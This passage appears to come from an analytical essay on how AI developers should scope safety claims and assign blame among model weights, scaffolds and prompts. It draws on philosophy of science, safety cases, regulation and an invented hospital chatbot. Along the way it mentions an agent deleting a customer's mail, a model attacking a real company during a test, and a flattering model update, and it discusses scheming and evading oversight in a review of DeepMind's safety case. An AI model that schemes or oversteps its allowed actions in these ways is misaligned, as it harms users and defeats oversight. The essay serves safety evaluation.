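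In the painkiller case, H is the claim that the weights are safe and O is the adult dose. R must describe the system prompt, tools and inference stack specifically enough to imply that safe weights would produce that dose. "Something else must have gone wrong" is too vague to imply this.

Grünbaum also thought scientists could sometimes test a hypothesis by itself, and his example was the geometry of physical space. Suppose surveyors find that the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. Someone who wants to keep Euclid's geometry could blame heat for distorting the measuring rods. But heat affects different materials differently, so surveyors can check for distortion by comparing rods of several materials. According to *In defense of Duhem* (1965), Grünbaum held that an experiment can test the geometry in isolation if the physical assumptions are suitably specified.

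*Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses* (1990) argues that the example fails even on modest assumptions about what it should prove, and that one of the theses Grünbaum discusses was never Duhem's. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute. They can run the same weights with many prompts and scaffolds that they have already tried with other models. If the unsafe dose appears every time, blaming the prompts and scaffolds would require a separate fault in each one, which is logically possible but hard to believe.

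### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for a developer that blames another component:

1. Notice: the developer published the exclusion before the failure.
2. Replacement: if someone replaces the blamed component and keeps everything else fixed, the failure goes away.
3. Even credit: the developer credits successes and failures to the same level, whether that is the weights or the whole product.
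4. New prediction: the revised claim has a consequence that nobody has checked and that could turn out to be false.

Advance notice of exclusions matters because almost every configuration looks unusual in some way once it has failed. Suppose a developer could plausibly call any of 20 features improper, and each independently occurs in 10% of configurations. Then 88% of configurations have at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88), so a developer that may choose the exclusion after a failure can excuse nearly nine failures in ten, whatever caused them. Notice also protects customers, who can plan only around exclusions they have seen. But notice isn't sufficient, because a developer can give notice of everything. OpenAI's o3-mini card comes close to doing so when it warns that performance may vary with the system prompt, system updates and other factors.

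Blaming another component is justified when replacing only that component removes the failure. The product must still work with the replacement, since a scaffold that blocks every answer would remove any failure. If the fault appeared in 1 answer out of 1,000, testers also need about 3,000 safe answers in a row before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). Customers rarely have the access to run this test, so a developer that wants them to believe its diagnosis has to publish the comparison or let someone else run it.

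A developer that blames scaffolds for bad results should also credit them for good ones. Otherwise it can improve the record of its weights by selecting the evidence. Suppose ten hospitals build products on the same weights and put 100 questions to each. Eight products give one unsafe dose each and the other two give 20 each, for a total of 48 in 1,000 answers, or 4.8%. If the developer blames the scaffolds of the two bad products and leaves them out, the rate falls to 8 in 800, or 1%. That may be fair, but if some of the good products have a scaffold that checks every dose against a table, their results can't be credited to the weights either, and the developer should leave them out too.

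In a product with safeguards, a safe answer doesn't prove that the weights worked. If the weights produce an adult dose and an output filter blocks it or a scaffold corrects it, the product succeeds although the weights failed. A developer therefore can't justify crediting every success to the weights by arguing that one bad part can cause a failure, whereas a safe answer requires every part to work. A developer that credits every success to the weights and attributes every failure to something else would give any weights a perfect record.

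The requirement that moving the blame produce a new prediction comes from Lakatos. If a developer says that its agent deleted a customer's mail because a summary had dropped the rule against it, an agent with the same weights should not delete the mail when the rule is restored. Ying and colleagues' experiments came out this way, though the result could have been different. A developer makes no such prediction if it blames "an unusual interaction that is no longer present" or a prompt that it has deleted and won't let anyone see.

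A developer can pass some of these tests and fail others. If it passes the replacement test but gave no notice, it may be right about what caused the failure, but its published claim is still refuted. If it gave notice but nobody has tried replacing the component, the claim is not refuted, and the cause remains unknown.

### Two models and two scaffolds

The replacement test has a limit that a small invented example makes clear. Two companies sell models A and B, and two others sell scaffolds X and Y. Testers put 1,000 questions about doses to each combination and get these rates of unsafe answers:

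| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 3% |
| Model B | 2% | 20% |

A hospital that uses model B in scaffold Y complains about a 20% failure rate. The maker of model B replaces scaffold Y with X, sees the rate fall to 2%, and blames the scaffold. The maker of scaffold Y replaces model B with A, sees the rate fall from 20% to 3%, and blames the model. Both have run a proper replacement test, and each is right that the other's component was a cause. Neither can call it the only cause, because replacing their own component would also have prevented most of the failures.

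Dividing the blame between the model and the scaffold doesn't help either. Starting from model A in scaffold X, changing only the scaffold adds 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and changing only the model adds nothing. If these effects simply added up, model B in scaffold Y would fail 3% of the time, but it fails 20% of the time. The other 17 points appear only when B and Y are combined. Perhaps Y puts the child's age at the end of a long record, where B often overlooks text and A doesn't.

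Claims about one component now depend on how people use it. If half of model B's customers use each scaffold, its average rate of unsafe doses is 11%. If 90% of them use X, the average is 3.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%). So a claim that B gives unsafe doses less than 5% of the time could be true one month and false the next without any change to the weights. A claim that B stays below 5% in every scaffold on the market is false, and its maker can't defend it by blaming Y, because Y is on the market. The table directly settles only claims about particular combinations, such as the claim that B in Y gives unsafe doses 20% of the time, give or take 2.5 points.

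More tests could still show which maker has more to fix. Suppose testers try Y with ten other models and B in ten other scaffolds. If Y works well with all ten models and B fails in six of the scaffolds, B will probably cause more trouble in future, so its maker has the stronger reason to change something. If Y does worse than B, Y's maker has the stronger reason. Either way, both components contributed to the hospital's 20%.

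Real failures can have the same structure. For example, agents in OpenCode lost their rules through a combination of the scaffold's deletions and the model's poor summaries.

### The tests applied to recent cases

Anthropic's explanation of the decline in Claude Code is well supported. Removing lines from the system prompt was a small replacement test, and the same models worked normally through the API, which was close to replacing the whole scaffold. The explanation also implied which models would be affected and on which dates, so it could have been proved false. Notice and even-handed credit matter less here because Anthropic was explaining a fault in its own product, not defending a safety claim.

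The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 is a harder case. Apollo knew that it was testing an early version, so Anthropic didn't invent the distinction between snapshots afterwards. The evidence from replacement is mixed, because Anthropic changed other parts of the training besides restoring the missing data. Anthropic's revised claim was that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models, which clearly implied a prediction about what Apollo's tests would find on the final weights. The prediction was worth making, but it should also have been checked by running those tests.

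xAI's July statement about Grok passes half of the replacement test. In the terms of the invented table, xAI filled in only the row for its own model. Its statement in May fares worse on prediction. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to review such changes. If unreviewed changes by employees had been the whole weakness, harmful instructions should not have reached Grok again. In July an outdated instruction got in through a code update. The May explanation may still be true, but as a diagnosis of what was wrong with the product it was incomplete.

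The main difficulty with the 2026 tests that reached real systems is assigning credit and blame consistently. If a successful hack in such a test counts as evidence about the model's abilities, then an attack on a real company in the same test counts as evidence about the model's behaviour, regardless of the filters on customers' products.

Anthropic first explained these as mainly failures of the setup, also without a replacement test to support that explanation. It has since added the misconfigured exercise to its pre-release checks, which is closer to what Lakatos wanted because future models can fail the exercise.

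### Exclusions that nobody foresaw

Developers can object that the notice test requires something impossible. Neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew that the test environment had a working internet connection, so neither could have excluded it in advance. A developer that sells a model to thousands of operators can't list everything they might do with it.

This is true, and it is a good reason to let developers narrow a claim after a failure, provided they do so openly. Popper's rule for changed definitions fits this case well. The narrower claim is a new one and needs to be examined as if nobody had made it before. The developer should say that the old claim was refuted, describe the failure, and then state the new claim.

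The new claim may also rest on much less evidence than the old one. Suppose a developer tests its weights in ten scaffolds, gets 1,000 answers from each, all of them safe, and claims that the weights give safe doses in any hospital's scaffold. The weights then fail in an eleventh scaffold, which summarises patients' records, and the developer narrows the claim to scaffolds that don't summarise records. If only three of the original ten qualify, only 3,000 of the safe answers support the new claim, and the highest rate of unsafe doses compatible with the evidence rises from about 0.03% to 0.1%.

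Some developers will answer that if every correction counts as a public defeat, they will publish very narrow claims from the start, or none. This objection has some force, and critics should treat a quick correction more kindly than a reinterpretation. But narrowing a claim silently harms other customers. A second hospital that summarises patients' records needs to know that the claim it relied on has failed for products like its own. If the developer says only that the original claim still stands, that hospital has no reason to change anything.

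How the developer narrows the claim also matters. Excluding each bad configuration as it turns up repeats Beta's first mistake, and customers should expect more exclusions to follow. A restriction that a hospital can easily check, such as "no tools and no summaries of earlier text", would be the equivalent of Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra. It would leave out many safe products. It could also still include some unsafe ones, so the developer would have to test the new claim on configurations that weren't used to choose the restriction.

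## Writing the component and version into the claim

A developer that has to narrow a claim after a failure usually left out a detail when it wrote the claim. Companies in nuclear power and aviation use safety cases to include such details beforehand. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated operational context. The developer writes the case before a major decision such as a release, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. All of them are supposed to assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics in older industries have accused them of giving false assurance.

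### System, setting and time

A safety case has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope, and disputes about components are mostly about scope. According to Buhl and colleagues, the scope should describe the system and its safeguards, who will have access to it and how long the case is valid. It should also list which later changes the case already allows for and which require updating the case.

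In their worked sketch, the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected gains from better scaffolds and prompts, and for some further training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case. A developer that accepted these terms couldn't dismiss a failure in the first year just because somebody had built a better scaffold.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines the system broadly. Its "AI macrosystem" includes the models, the ordinary software around them and the people who help keep them safe. For GPT-4, this means millions of running copies, the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for restricting the service. The deployment setting is whatever the macrosystem interacts with, such as users and online services. The deployment window is the period of operation, and extending it requires a new assessment.

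A developer could count a hospital's own scaffold as part of the macrosystem or as part of the setting. It has to argue that the scaffold is safe in the first case, and in the second it still has to justify its assumptions about the scaffold, such as that hospitals won't switch off the dose check. Clymer and colleagues make justifying such assumptions a separate step, before any analysis of how the AI might behave.

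The type of argument also affects what the claim is about. In their terms, an inability argument has to hold with every restriction removed, even if anyone could download the model, so it is about the weights. A control argument depends on monitoring and other restrictions, so it is about a configuration. A developer that starts with an inability argument and later points to its filters has switched from a claim about the weights to a claim about a configuration.

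A single safety case can include upstream work on a model and downstream work on its uses as separate modules. McDermid and colleagues sketch such a case, in which an argument about a general-purpose model supports arguments about models for specific purposes and about the whole system. It is difficult to translate general weaknesses into particular dangers. For example, a hospital can't work out what could happen to a child just from knowing that "the model sometimes overlooks details".

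Chemical engineers have a method for this, in which they go through a plant with prompts such as "omission", "too much" and "other than". For the painkiller question, these prompts would suggest answers that omit the dose, give too high a dose or are about the wrong drug. McDermid and colleagues think extending the method to general-purpose AI will take research.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

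In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main claim was that a model, called X in the diagram, would be unable to do severe harm in a deployment called Y, whether or not the model was misaligned. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the case and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. They couldn't determine what X and Y stood for:

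- The "AI model" might be the language model alone, or it might include a scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The case also didn't explain what happens when DeepMind updates the model.
- "Internal deployment" might mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Chrome.
- The case was supposed to cover "immediate successors" within four months, but DeepMind tied this limit to no measurable condition.

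To see how much the boundary mattered, the reviewers drew up their own model of a deployed system, with eleven components including the language model, memory, tools, safety monitors and the people who approve actions. DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model.

DeepMind had argued that a model needs stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm by scheming. It concluded from its tests that Gemini didn't have enough of these abilities. The reviewers replied that the rest of the system can supply part of both. A system prompt, stored notes and search results can give a model information about its surroundings that it couldn't have worked out in a test. A scaffold can also link steps that each look harmless into a harmful sequence.

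The reviewers also noticed that what DeepMind called an inability argument relied on human oversight. That makes it partly a control argument by Clymer and colleagues' definitions. If Google relaxed its oversight, the case could fail without any change to Gemini.

The period was also a problem because developers work to improve situational awareness and planning, which make a model more useful, while DeepMind's case depends on the model not having too much of either. A developer trying to strengthen the abilities its safety case assumes are limited needs a good reason for choosing four months, or any other period.

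Some of this criticism may be harsh, because the reviewers applied the standards for a decision to deploy a model without being able to establish whether DeepMind had used the case for such a decision or meant it as research. X and Y are natural placeholders in a research template. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications. Still, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, and readers of a model card want to know about a particular product.

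*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers state the exact version, the deployment context, the evidence that would overturn the conclusion and "what changes to the model or deployment would invalidate the case".

### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical software have a similar problem, because a program that they retrain after approval is no longer the one the regulator examined. Since December 2022, U.S. law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The maker can then make changes consistent with the plan without a new application. The device must be safe and effective without any of the changes, so a maker can't get a poor product approved by promising to improve it.

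FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this to devices that use AI. The plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, and they have to stay within the device's intended use. For an invented program that checks doses on hospital prescriptions, the rules would work like this:

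| Change | New submission needed? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on recent prescriptions, with an error rate within the plan's limit | No, if the plan lists it |
| The same retraining, with an error rate above the limit | Yes |
| Reading prescriptions from another brand of records software | No, if the plan lists it and the program passes the plan's tests |
| Prescribing doses instead of checking them | Yes, because the intended use has changed |

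Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, known as a predicate. If the earlier device has a change control plan, the law also requires the predicate to be the version that the FDA cleared or approved before the planned changes.

AI developers could adopt a similar rule for their own updates. Suppose a chatbot states an unsafe dose in 0.1% of answers, and its developer accepts any update that is at most 20% worse than the previous version. After ten updates the rate could be 0.62% (0.1% × 1.2¹⁰), even though every update passed. If the developer compared each update with the original instead, the same 20% limit would keep the rate at or below 0.12%.

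These plans suit a company that controls its own changes. A hospital that rents a model can plan edits to its system prompt, but it can't plan for a new inference stack that the developer doesn't mention. The plans also depend on a defined intended use, which a general chatbot doesn't have.

### Where the law places the duty

Some legal duties concern the model and others the finished product, so the law doesn't treat every silent update alike.

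The European Union's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. The provider of a general-purpose model generally has to keep its technical documentation up to date and give information to companies that build on the model. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count, much as under an FDA plan. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

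Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a general-purpose model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider belongs to the same model. All the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI made by further training would therefore count as one model. This stops a provider from escaping its duties by giving an update a new name, but it also means that "the same model" in law can refer to weights that behave very differently.

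As a rule of thumb, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A hospital that fine-tunes the model with 10²⁰ operations uses 100,000 times less than that, even if the fine-tuning removes the model's caution about doses. System prompts and scaffolds involve no training, so they can't make a hospital the provider of a model, although it may be the provider of a system.

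California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. OpenAI expected its flattering GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so a rule like this could have missed it. SB 53 also focuses on catastrophic risks, which don't include a wrong dose for one child.

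The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control is liable as a manufacturer. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. That could matter a great deal when only the developer has the logs and the old system prompt.

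| Rules | Silent update by the developer | Change by another company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | New weights require updated documentation; a new system prompt mostly doesn't | Covered only if the retraining is very large |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Any component, if the change is a substantial modification | The same, and that company becomes the provider |
| SB 53 | New weights, if the developer considers the modification substantial | Not covered, unless that company is itself a frontier developer |
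| Product Liability Directive | Any component under the manufacturer's control, once a defect causes injury or other covered damage | A substantial modification makes that company liable |

The inference fault in Claude Opus 4.1 and the word limit in Claude Code did not change any weights. SB 53 would probably not have applied to either, and the directive would apply to such faults only if they caused covered damage. None of these rules gives a hospital a general right to know when a system prompt changes. The hospital would have to get that information through its contract or from the safety claim.

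### A claim for CareBot

The following claim is for CareBot, the invented hospital chatbot with pinned weights from an earlier example. The developer limits the claim to the one configuration it tested, following Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposal to match a claim to the level of its evidence.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | carebot-2026-03-01, identified by the hash of the file; no compressed or fine-tuned copies |
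| Inference stack | Release 14, on the developer's servers |
| System prompt | Version 12; hospitals may add their name and contact details |
| Tools and scaffold | Search of the developer's dose tables; no other tools and no summaries of earlier text |
| Filters | Dose checker, release 5, switched on |
| Permitted uses | Questions in English from parents and staff about common painkillers for children aged 2 to 12 |
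| Property | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers state a dose above the maximum in a published medical reference |
| Test | 10,000 questions on 10 March 2026, with 3 unsafe doses |
| Period | 1 April to 30 September 2026 |
| Events that void it | The developer announces a change to any component listed here, or a hospital makes a change that these entries don't permit (for that hospital only) |
| Unannounced changes | If the developer changes a component without telling hospitals, the claim applies to the changed product |

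The test supports the claim, though not by much. With 3 unsafe doses in 10,000 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 0.09%, just under the claimed limit of 0.1%. Now suppose four things go wrong:

| Failure | Does it refute the claim? |
|---|---|
| In May, a hospital asks 5,000 new questions and gets 20 unsafe doses. The search tool had returned a table for adults. | Yes |
| A hospital adds software that summarises long conversations. The summaries drop the child's age, and CareBot gives adult doses. | No |
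| In June, the developer replaces the dose checker without telling anyone. A hospital then gets 40 unsafe doses in 4,000 answers. | Yes |
| In July, one parent gets one unsafe dose from the listed configuration. | No |

In May, the developer may be able to show that the weights were fine by repeating the questions with the right table. That would be a good diagnosis, but the claim is still false because it includes the search tool. If the rate of unsafe doses were at the limit of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 answers would contain about 5, and fewer than one in a million such samples would contain 20 or more by chance.

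The hospital with the summaries has no evidence about its own product, but it could have known this in advance from the exclusion in the claim. Such notice is one of the four tests for reassigning a failure.

The last field is there because of June's failure. Without it, the developer could argue that the claim lapsed when the silent update replaced release 5 of the dose checker, so the failure didn't refute it. With the field, only an announcement can end the claim early, so hospitals will know to stop relying on it.

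The single unsafe dose in July harms a child as much as any other, but the claim allowed for it. If hospitals ask CareBot 200,000 questions a month, a rate just under the limit would produce almost 200 unsafe doses. A hospital that works this out may decide that the claim isn't good enough, even though it's true.

The list of events that void the claim must never include an unsafe answer, because no failure could then refute the claim. The permitted uses also shouldn't be described with a phrase such as "proper use", because the developer could decide what it means after a failure.

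A written claim helps the developer's own staff too. UK AISI, the government institute that found ways past Fable's filters, gives the example of a team responding to a jailbreak posted on social media. The team could consult the safety case from the launch to decide whether the existing safeguards are enough.

### Too many configurations to test

One objection to this kind of claim is that hospitals want more than one configuration. Suppose they choose among 20 system prompts, 3 scaffolds and 2 filter settings, and can switch 10 tools on or off independently. That makes 20 × 3 × 2 × 2¹⁰, or 122,880 configurations. Testing each with 3,000 questions, about the number needed to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, would require almost 369 million answers.

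One reply is to test the worst permitted case. If a model can't help make a nerve agent even after skilled testers turn off its filters, fine-tune it and build the best scaffold they can, the developer needn't repeat the test with the filters on. Clymer and colleagues would support an inability argument this way. They acknowledge that testers won't find the best scaffold for every task, so they want a margin of safety, which developers can measure by trying the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. They also suggest watching for better scaffolds after release, but this helps only if the weights are secure and the developer can still withdraw the model.

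The worst-case approach is much less useful for tendencies, because nobody knows in advance which configuration is worst. Removing a safeguard doesn't always make a product less safe. For example, in long conversations about child safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on claude.ai than with no system prompt.

The developer can also define an envelope, the limits within which the claim is supposed to hold, and test a random sample from inside it. Engineers set similar limits for self-driving cars when they specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. If the developer tests 300 of the 122,880 configurations and all of them pass, it can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% would fail the same test. This takes 900,000 answers, compared with 369 million for testing every configuration.

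But 1% of the configurations is still about 1,200, and a large hospital chain might use one of them everywhere. The developer should therefore also test the most popular configurations individually. The sample provides no evidence about products outside the envelope, so the limits must be ones a hospital can check itself.

Neither method can easily rule out very rare failures. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety engineering may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations. To support that rate by testing, the developer would need about three million safe answers in a row from a single configuration. For a harm that serious, the claim also needs evidence about how the product works, such as a dose check that doesn't depend on the model.

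A developer can cover configurations that don't exist yet by retesting after listed changes, as the FDA's plans allow. The developer decides in advance which tests a new system prompt or a new set of weights must pass. This method misses changes that nobody listed or reported, including those made by other companies, and it can miss new dangers to an unchanged product. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest that a new jailbreak should trigger an update of the safety case, though someone must first tell the developer about it.

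Retesting takes time as well. If CareBot's developer releases an update every two weeks and then tests it for five days, hospitals have a tested product on only 9 of every 14 days. The developer could finish the tests before each release, but then urgent fixes would also arrive five days late. A change control plan could allow a shorter test for urgent fixes, but the developer would have to tell hospitals that the evidence for those versions is weaker until the full test is done.
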